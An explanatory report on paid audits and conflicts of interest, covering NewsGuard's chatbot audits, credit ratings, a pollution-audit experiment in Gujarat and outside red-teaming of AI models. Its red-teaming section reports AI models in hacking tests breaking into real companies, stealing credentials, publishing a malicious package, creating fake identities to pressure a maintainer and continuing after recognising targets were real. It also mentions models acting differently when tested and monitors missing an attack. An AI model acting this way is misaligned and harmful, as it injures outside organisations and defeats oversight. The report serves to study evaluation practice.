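The other chatbot stays at 30%. Some of the improvement is real, because the buyer's users will see fewer of those eight falsehoods. But the two chatbots are equally bad on false claims that NewsGuard hasn't catalogued, and a reader who saw only the 10% and 30% figures would think otherwise. Auditors could avoid this by testing chatbots on claims that NewsGuard has never sold, preferably ones somebody else chose.

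If money did affect NewsGuard's judgement, the direction of the bias isn't obvious. Reporting high failure rates helps it win new customers, but reporting low ones pleases existing customers and suggests that its product works. Publishing only an average across all chatbots, as NewsGuard normally did in its first year, makes it pointless to favour one developer but doesn't help readers choose a chatbot. Naming the chatbots is more useful, and a list of which developers are customers would let outsiders look for signs of favouritism.

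NewsGuard says it gives users accurate information and doesn't censor anyone. In its public statement on its legal battles, it answers charges of political bias and government control but doesn't discuss its sales to AI developers. It points out that publishers from across the political spectrum have complained about low ratings, and that in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Consortium News, a left-leaning website.

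### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's dispute with NewsGuard is about the company's ratings of news sites. Advertisers and their agencies use the ratings to decide where to place ads, so a low score can cost a site money. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

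In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records on its ratings, methods and communications, and to identify the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then asked the agency in January 2026 to withdraw the order. NewsGuard argued that the investigation was retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, and that its own criteria are transparent and apolitical, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. It sued the FTC in February. The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation and rejected NewsGuard's request in March. The agency maintained that it needed the records to investigate collusion over advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

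The FTC has since dropped its demand for the records, but restrictions on NewsGuard's customers remain. When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merged, the FTC imposed a condition that effectively bars Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states acted against what they called collusion among the largest advertising agencies. The resulting settlement bars Dentsu, WPP and Publicis from directing clients' money based on views about the truthfulness of news or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC told the court that the settlement had resolved its reason for wanting the records. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made the retaliation worse by stopping it from selling to the agencies.

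Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the FTC's measures while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and an appeals panel has since questioned its lawyer about the harm it suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal was apparently still undecided in late 2026, and no court has ruled on whether the ratings are biased against conservative outlets.

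The dispute could also affect NewsGuard's work on AI. If the company loses sales to advertising agencies, fees from chatbot makers will probably make up a larger share of its income, and it will have more to lose by giving one of them a bad result.

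## What happens when the audited company pays the auditor?

NewsGuard has other customers besides the chatbot makers it tests, but in many older audit markets the audited party pays the whole fee and chooses the auditor. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A client that can get several opinions also has a reason to publish only the most favourable one. This practice, known as rating shopping, can mislead people even if every auditor is honest.

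Bond-rating agencies used to charge investors, but an investor could pass a rating on to people who hadn't paid. The agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was spreading (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Audits of AI models have a similar problem. Once a report is public, its readers have little reason to buy it, so the developer may be the only party willing to pay.

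### The best of three honest scores

Suppose an AI developer pays three evaluation firms to score a model's safety out of 100. The true score is 70. Each firm is honest and right on average, but its score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall between 65 and 75. The developer publishes only the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the best of three scores exceeds the truth on average by

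3*σ* / (2√π) ≈ 0.85*σ*.

With *σ* = 5, the gain is 4.2 points, and the published score averages 74.2. Nobody has cheated, and an honest firm gave the published score.

The gain grows with the number of evaluations. The last column of the table shows what happens if a regulator sets a pass mark of 75, which is above this model's true score.

| Evaluations | Average gain from publishing the best | Chance that at least one reaches 75 |
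|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 58% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 82% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 97% |
| 100 | 12.5 | over 99.9% |

Each extra evaluation adds less than the one before. The first ten add 7.7 points, and the next ninety add only 4.8. No developer would hire a hundred firms, but a developer that can privately test many versions of a model before a leaderboard lists it gets some of the same benefit for less money.

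A client can also shop for a good score with a single evaluator if it can withhold the result. If it publishes only when the score is above 70, the published scores will average 74.0, almost the same as the best of three scores. The legal AI vendors that withdrew from the Vals AI comparisons were able to withhold their results, whatever their reasons for leaving.

A client gains less from shopping among evaluators when they make the same mistakes, because their results differ less. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 4.2 points to 3.0.

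More evaluations would help readers if the developer had to publish them all, because the average of three scores has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, against 5 for a single score. Even a reader who sees only the best score can do better than with a single evaluation by subtracting 4.2 points, provided they know it is the best of three. A reader who takes the best score at face value does worse, with a root-mean-square error of 5.6 points. Companies also become harder to compare. A model with a true score of 68 whose developer publishes the best of three scores will, on average, appear better than a model with a true score of 70 that was evaluated once.

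### Complex products and trusting investors

Borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet ratings of mortgage securities became badly inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp proposed an explanation that doesn't require any agency to lie. They assumed that each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value and that the seller can choose which forecasts to publish. When the asset is simple, the forecasts nearly agree, so the seller gains little by shopping for ratings. As assets become more complex, the forecasts differ more. In the example above, when the standard deviation rises from 1 point to 5, the gain from getting three evaluations rises from 0.8 points to 4.2. The explanation also assumes that buyers don't allow for the ratings they never see.

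*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that may lie. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal about which kind it is, which is right with probability *e*. The agency sets its fee in advance and shows the seller its proposed rating. The seller pays only if it wants that rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing.

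Some investors trust any rating, and the rest understand the agency's incentives. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, and this loss of reputation costs the agency future profits worth *R*. Bolton and colleagues admit that it is somewhat extreme to assume investors can tell, since real investors can rarely be sure.

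Consider an agency whose signal is bad. It can lie and collect the fee *F*. Investors catch it only if the investment really is bad, which has probability *e*, and then defaults, which has probability *p*. Lying therefore pays if

*F* > *epR*.

If *e* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.2, the chance of exposure is 18%, and the agency will be honest only if its future business is worth more than about 5.6 fees. In a boom, defaults seem less likely and more investors are trusting, so agencies have more to gain from inflating ratings and less to fear. The model also predicts more leniency towards sellers who bring a lot of business. Twelve firms had arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in one sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined.

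Bolton and colleagues find that one agency can serve investors better than two. Two honest ratings contain more information than one, but a second agency also gives the seller another chance at a good rating to show to trusting investors. In the basic model, the harm outweighs the benefit under a broad range of conditions. In an extended version, where the agency's future profits depend on how the market works instead of being fixed in advance, the harm always outweighs the benefit. The comparison assumes that a large enough share of investors are trusting to make shopping for ratings worthwhile, so it doesn't apply to a market where every buyer asks how many ratings the seller obtained.

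In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main rating agencies to agree to charge sellers upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to lie, but the seller can still hide a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues would therefore require the publication of every rating a seller requests. They also recommend oversight of agencies' methods, because an agency that already has its fee may do careless work.

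### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on audits paid for by the audited company comes from factories in Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Many of them choose and pay a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

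This system already had safeguards. The regulator could strip auditors of their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while doing the work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

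Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, of which they had randomly put 233 under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
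2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. A back-check repeats part of an audit to see whether the first result was accurate. Half of these took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

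The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of both groups, with these results across all the pollutants:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
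| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings at ordinary plants fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks did. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

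Some firms audited plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same auditor under both sets of rules. At plants under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The same firms changed what they reported when their incentives changed, so better auditors volunteering for the new scheme can't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it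 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The way the regulator punished violations probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were orders to cut off the plant's power or warnings of closure. Fewer than 10% of its responses were that severe when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

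The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the four changes, because the first three started together and every plant in the new scheme got all four. When pay for accuracy started a year later, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised it separately. They also think the changes depend on one another. Auditors who got higher pay without back-checks could simply keep the money, and back-checks would do little while plants could still choose a lenient auditor. A regulator that copied only one of the changes couldn't count on the same result.

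Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the scheme's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They note that two years may be too short to see its weaknesses, since auditors could eventually collude with the people who check them. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report, under both the old and new rules.

### More competitors, easier passes

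Governments often try to improve a market by letting in more sellers. Politicians long asked for this in credit ratings, where Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated. A third agency, Fitch, then grew from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under more and less competition.

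Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share of the market, and their ratings were a worse guide to bond prices and defaults. When there was little competition, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safer ("investment grade"), but only 2.2 times as likely when there was more competition. These figures come from one version of the analysis, but the other measures showed the same pattern.

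Becker and Milbourn found that ratings became a worse guide to default where Fitch was strong, but companies' accounts did not. This suggests that the result wasn't caused by Fitch growing fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. Rating shopping can't explain the result either, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all American corporate bonds even if the borrower refuses to pay, so a borrower can't suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition made a good reputation less profitable and so less worth protecting. Their study supports Bolton and colleagues' conclusion that competition can do harm, but not their explanation that it does so by helping sellers shop for ratings.

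Car owners can shop for a lenient inspector more easily than bond issuers can. Where private garages test vehicles' emissions, a driver whose car fails can go elsewhere next time. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The paper argues that the problem is worst where rules restrict price competition, because garages there compete by offering easier tests instead of cheaper ones. A false pass benefits both the driver and the garage, but harms people who breathe the exhaust.

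Stricter standards may achieve little if inspectors adjust. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* examines a state that tightened its emissions limits. Over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the new limits applied. The number of results also dropped abruptly at the legal limit, much like the Gujarat auditors' readings.

Competition doesn't always make checkers lenient. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which insurance ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market with only one rater, and another that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Stock analysts differ from bond raters in two ways that probably matter. The institutional investors who use their advice pay them indirectly, and many of their predictions prove right or wrong within months, while a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years.

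### When reputation keeps auditors honest

The main argument for the auditee-pays model is that an auditor's reputation is its most valuable asset. Companies pay a credit rating agency for good ratings because investors believe them, and if investors stopped believing the agency, nobody would pay for its ratings. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, described the agency's track record in 1995 as "our bread and butter". On this view, the short-term gain from pleasing one client is too small to justify risking that reputation.

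There is some evidence that concern for reputation restrains auditors paid by the companies they audit. Becker and Milbourn cite work on the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, which found that this concern outweighed any conflict of interest. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after fraud came to light at Enron, the energy company it audited, which shows how severe the penalty for a damaged reputation can be.

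But reputation works only under certain conditions, which the inequality *F* > *epR* helps identify. People must discover false verdicts often enough for *ep* to matter. The auditor must expect enough future profit for *R* to be large, which is why Becker and Milbourn think reputation works best with modest competition. Customers who lose faith in a monopoly auditor, however, have nowhere else to go, so some theories predict that a rival makes the threat of losing customers more credible. Most importantly, the people who choose the auditor must want accuracy. In Gujarat, a plant that wanted an easy audit would prefer a firm known for leniency, and a firm could build its business on that reputation.

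Reputation is also weaker protection when an auditor has few clients. Suppose each client pays one fee a year, and an auditor caught lying would lose three years of income. With 20 clients, it would lose 60 fees. At an 18% chance of exposure, the expected loss from lying for one client is 10.8 fees, far more than the one fee it would gain. With two clients, it would lose only six fees, and the expected loss is 1.08 fees, barely more than the gain. If the chance of exposure fell from 18% to 10%, the expected loss would be 0.6 fees and lying would be profitable.

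Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may discipline auditors better in concentrated markets than in Gujarat's. But they say recent American history shows that even a few large firms don't reliably produce honest reports without supervision. One example is the credit ratings market before 2008, which had only three large agencies.

### What carries over to AI audits

The market for checking frontier models has several of the features that caused trouble elsewhere. It has very few large customers, and they release new models often, so the next contract always comes up soon. The quality of an audit is also hard to verify. If a missed fault would cause harm only in rare circumstances, the chance of exposure may be well below the 18% in the example.

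In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance to work out who should audit advanced AI. They say auditors chosen by the audited company are lenient in order to win the next contract, while auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work. Public bodies were more involved in regimes where the risks were serious and hard to verify and a few companies dominated the industry. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit security and governance, and run tests that need only a model's outputs.

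These recommendations are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because Stein and colleagues described how existing regimes work and didn't measure which produced more accurate audits. They point out that public bodies can be slower than private firms to hire and to shift resources, which is a serious drawback when the models change every few months.

AI audits could also be more honest than bond ratings and emissions tests because some evaluators live mainly on donations and don't need a developer's fee. That removes the most direct reason for leniency, although they may still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and donors can have their own preferences. If donors care about accuracy, a reputation for rigour will bring in money, whereas in Gujarat's ordinary market a plant could avoid a rigorous auditor by hiring another.

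Public access to many models is another advantage. Any competent researcher can ask a released chatbot the same questions a paid evaluator asked, whereas an ordinary investor can't inspect the thousands of mortgages behind a security. For faults that are easy to trigger, these unofficial checks may make a bad evaluation much more likely to be exposed than a bad credit rating was. Outsiders can't check a model that a developer uses only internally, or repeat tests that an evaluator ran with the safeguards switched off. A different result also doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator was wrong, because the developer may have changed the model since the paid evaluation.

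Proposals to pay AI auditors from a common fund resemble the Gujarat scheme, but parts of that scheme would be harder to copy. Its accuracy bonus depended on a second measurement of the same quantity, such as the concentration of particles in a chimney. A second evaluator can similarly repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack and compare the scores. But an opinion on whether a developer's security is good enough can't be checked against a second measurement, and two honest auditors might disagree about it. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, for a few hundred plants that mostly made textiles.

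## What does a red-team test show, and what happens when it goes wrong?

Before a major release, an AI developer often hires an outside red team to test how dangerous the model could be. The developer chooses the team, usually pays it, and may control what the team publishes, much as factories and bond issuers do in older audit markets. Unlike an emissions test, red-teaming also risks causing real break-ins. The tester switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to break into simulated computers, and in 2026 models from four developers broke into real ones.

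### From contract to report

The developer and the tester first sign a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and both the contract's terms and the work produced under it are confidential. Testers may use that work in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

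The two sides also agree on a scope, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI then gives the tester an early version of the model, sometimes with its safeguards off. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

A released model usually comes with classifiers, separate filters that block requests for things like malware. A test with the filters on measures how well the product resists misuse. A test with them off measures what the model itself can do, which matters if someone later gets around the filters.

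For cyberattacks, the usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester builds a simulated network, hides secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The model then works alone, often for hours. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company runs at least thousands of these simulations before a release, on the new model and at least one other for comparison. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to do this.

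Afterwards the developer summarises the findings in its system card, and the tester may publish a longer report once the developer has approved it, as Irregular did with its assessment of GPT-5. The developer's edits can be small. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI had it remove one reference to an unpublished draft, which didn't change METR's conclusions. Readers know about that edit only because METR mentioned it, and they can't tell how often other testers accept larger edits or give up on publishing.

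OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the financial reward for any single favourable verdict, as did the upfront fees that New York's attorney general secured from rating agencies in 2008. But the tester may still want the next contract, and the developer can still refuse to approve a report it dislikes.

### What a clean result is worth

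Suppose a red team spends three days on a model and reports that it couldn't complete an attack. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Say the developer thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance the model had the ability. If the test would reveal it 70% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 11%. If the test would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 26%.

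Time and money strongly affect that probability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release. AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model's capability, so OpenAI recommends treating such results as lower bounds.

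Results also depend on the model's harness, the software that gives it tools, preserves its notes and lets it retry failed steps. The same model may fail a long task in a simple harness but finish it in a better one. Attackers can build harnesses too. AISI's red team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build one for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, and found a single technique that got past them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Testers who only typed in prompts might have missed how serious the weakness was.

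A low success rate can also mean a high risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model breaks into a system in 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. If a model does something dangerous in only one run out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 independent runs has a 90% chance of missing it. Even after 10,000 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three.

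Some red-team tests find no problem only because the test is broken. If a file is missing or the target machine is offline, the model fails the task and looks harmless. METR (2026) and OpenAI both warn that models may notice they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Irregular was not involved, but the news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across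 six runs, all in test environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

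In the second, the simulation included instructions for a made-up firm's new developers to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name. It registered an email address, opened an account on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and published the package there. PyPI removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

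In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations by 30 July, when it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found them while preparing material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then ran a first-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

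The search results are fairly good evidence, since they included all the known cases. But Claude was looking for misconduct by other Claude models, and models from one family may share blind spots. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the attack as if nothing real was at stake.

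Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Meta's Muse Spark also broke into a real company. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by the same vendor, Irregular. Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

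| Developer | Models | Disclosed incidents | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four Claude models | Four, over seven runs | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not named | One | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark | One | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini | Three | 18 September |

The table's total of nine counts incidents, not victims. According to Irregular, different models attacked the same real domain, so some developers may be describing break-ins at the same organisation.

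### One issue or several?

In August, Irregular published its own account, attributing all the disclosures to "the same underlying issue", which it traced to a single test scenario where the model helped a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data. Irregular's engineers had checked the invented company name but missed a little-known real domain. They gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses, and the models kept to those addresses in the vast majority of runs. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

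Anthropic's account doesn't fit this description. Its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one depended on the name Irregular gave its fictional company. The PyPI attack and the scan of 9,000 targets would have happened under any name. All the incidents depended on the open internet connection, so Irregular is right that they shared a cause but seems to be wrong that they came from a single scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The difference affects the remedy, because more careful checks of company names would have prevented only some of the attacks, while sealing the network would have prevented all of them.

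The Record also noted that Irregular gave no total, only words such as "several" and "a handful". The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular had earlier declined to say whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. The Record went too far in writing that Irregular's account contained nothing new, because the turnaround time and the 1-in-10,000 figure do not appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's disclosures.

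The timing of Irregular's account is harder to defend. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers", but Google had made none. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google thought the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Readers of Irregular's account in August would have concluded that three developers were involved. Confidentiality terms may have stopped Irregular from naming a fourth, but it could probably have published the number of developers involved.

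The companies also differ on who left the connection open. OpenAI and Meta describe a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepts that either company could have found the fault by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs. Irregular accepts that the access was unintentional and promises clearer agreements about each test's setup. It also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A source told Sabin that these tests typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on procedures. If the source is right, each side could have believed it was following the plan.

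Irregular maintains that the name mix-up shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. In July, Anthropic similarly called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript, which they had edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the real incident, but when the researchers restarted it, it usually continued too.

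Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning in its models as well as the open connection. This is more believable than its first account because Anthropic could have blamed only its vendor's mistake. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the incidents as a problem with managing suppliers rather than with how the models behave, and Anthropic's new account weakens that reading.

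### Four developers, one vendor

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) called Irregular a single point of failure. Developers don't have many alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely.

Sharing a vendor makes failures happen together, but it doesn't necessarily increase the total. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of running a faulty environment in a given year. If four developers share one vendor, there is a 5% chance that all four are affected. If each has its own, there is a 19% chance that at least one is affected but almost no chance that all are. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 either way. Simultaneous failures are worse if the public relies on one developer's tests to make up for gaps in another's.

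A shared vendor can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If the four developers had used separate vendors, the other three might not have heard about the fault until Anthropic published its account, and their own vendors could have had different faults.

A vendor with few rivals may also have less to fear from a mistake. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both said they looked forward to working with Irregular again. Returning to Irregular may be sensible, since a vendor that has just repaired its systems could be safer than an untested replacement.

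The short deadlines probably made the fault harder to notice. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run takes up roughly half of a 72-hour window and more than two-thirds of a 48-hour one, which leaves little time to read transcripts before the results are due. Automated monitoring is also difficult, because the logs of a hacking test contain hacking even when nothing has gone wrong. But neither Irregular nor its customers blame the deadlines, and the most useful check would have been quick. Trying to load an outside website from the test machine would have shown whether it was sealed.

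The customers could have made that check themselves. Anthropic's first known incident was in January, but it didn't find the problem until late July. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company-wide security effort it had begun in April missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run.

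A developer has a limited incentive to check more carefully whether its model reaches the internet during a test, because it pays for the test to learn about the model and may still get a usable score. The organisations that the models hacked had no contract with anyone involved, like a student whose honest essay a detector flags. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about whether any of those organisations were considering legal action.

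Since the incidents, Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic now asks outside cyber testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that the challenge has a solution, and to monitor the model as it works. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network. The statement would then be false, and a model may treat whatever it has reached as simulated. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, likewise recommends clear instructions about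 scope, restricted network access and prior testing of the controls, but it is voluntary.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI, a public tester, made related mistakes in the same month, though no developer was paying it. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

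In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and used them. Repeated runs of a test may therefore not be independent, although the usual arithmetic for clean results assumes they are. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided.

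AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it hadn't told them what they could and couldn't do there. Some prompts also contained errors that made the challenge look impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts. AISI concedes that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

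In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, while Irregular's figure was fewer than 1 in 10,000. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Irregular's covers several models and different exercises, and some of AISI's prompts made the challenge look impossible. But the gap suggests that Irregular's low rate is weak evidence of how often a capable model would attack outsiders in a different test.

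AISI did better than Irregular at finding and reporting its failure. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. This was partly luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring and AISI had no monitoring of the test itself. AISI published the number of incidents and named the models a week later, the day after it told OpenAI. Irregular has still not published a total.

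## Can benchmark firms and leaderboards stay neutral?

Most people who choose an AI model rely on public scores, and few read red-team reports. These scores come either from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a way to mark the answers) or from a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Readers see the scores for free, so the firms that produce them have to earn money elsewhere, often from the companies whose models they score.

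### How benchmarks and votes produce a score

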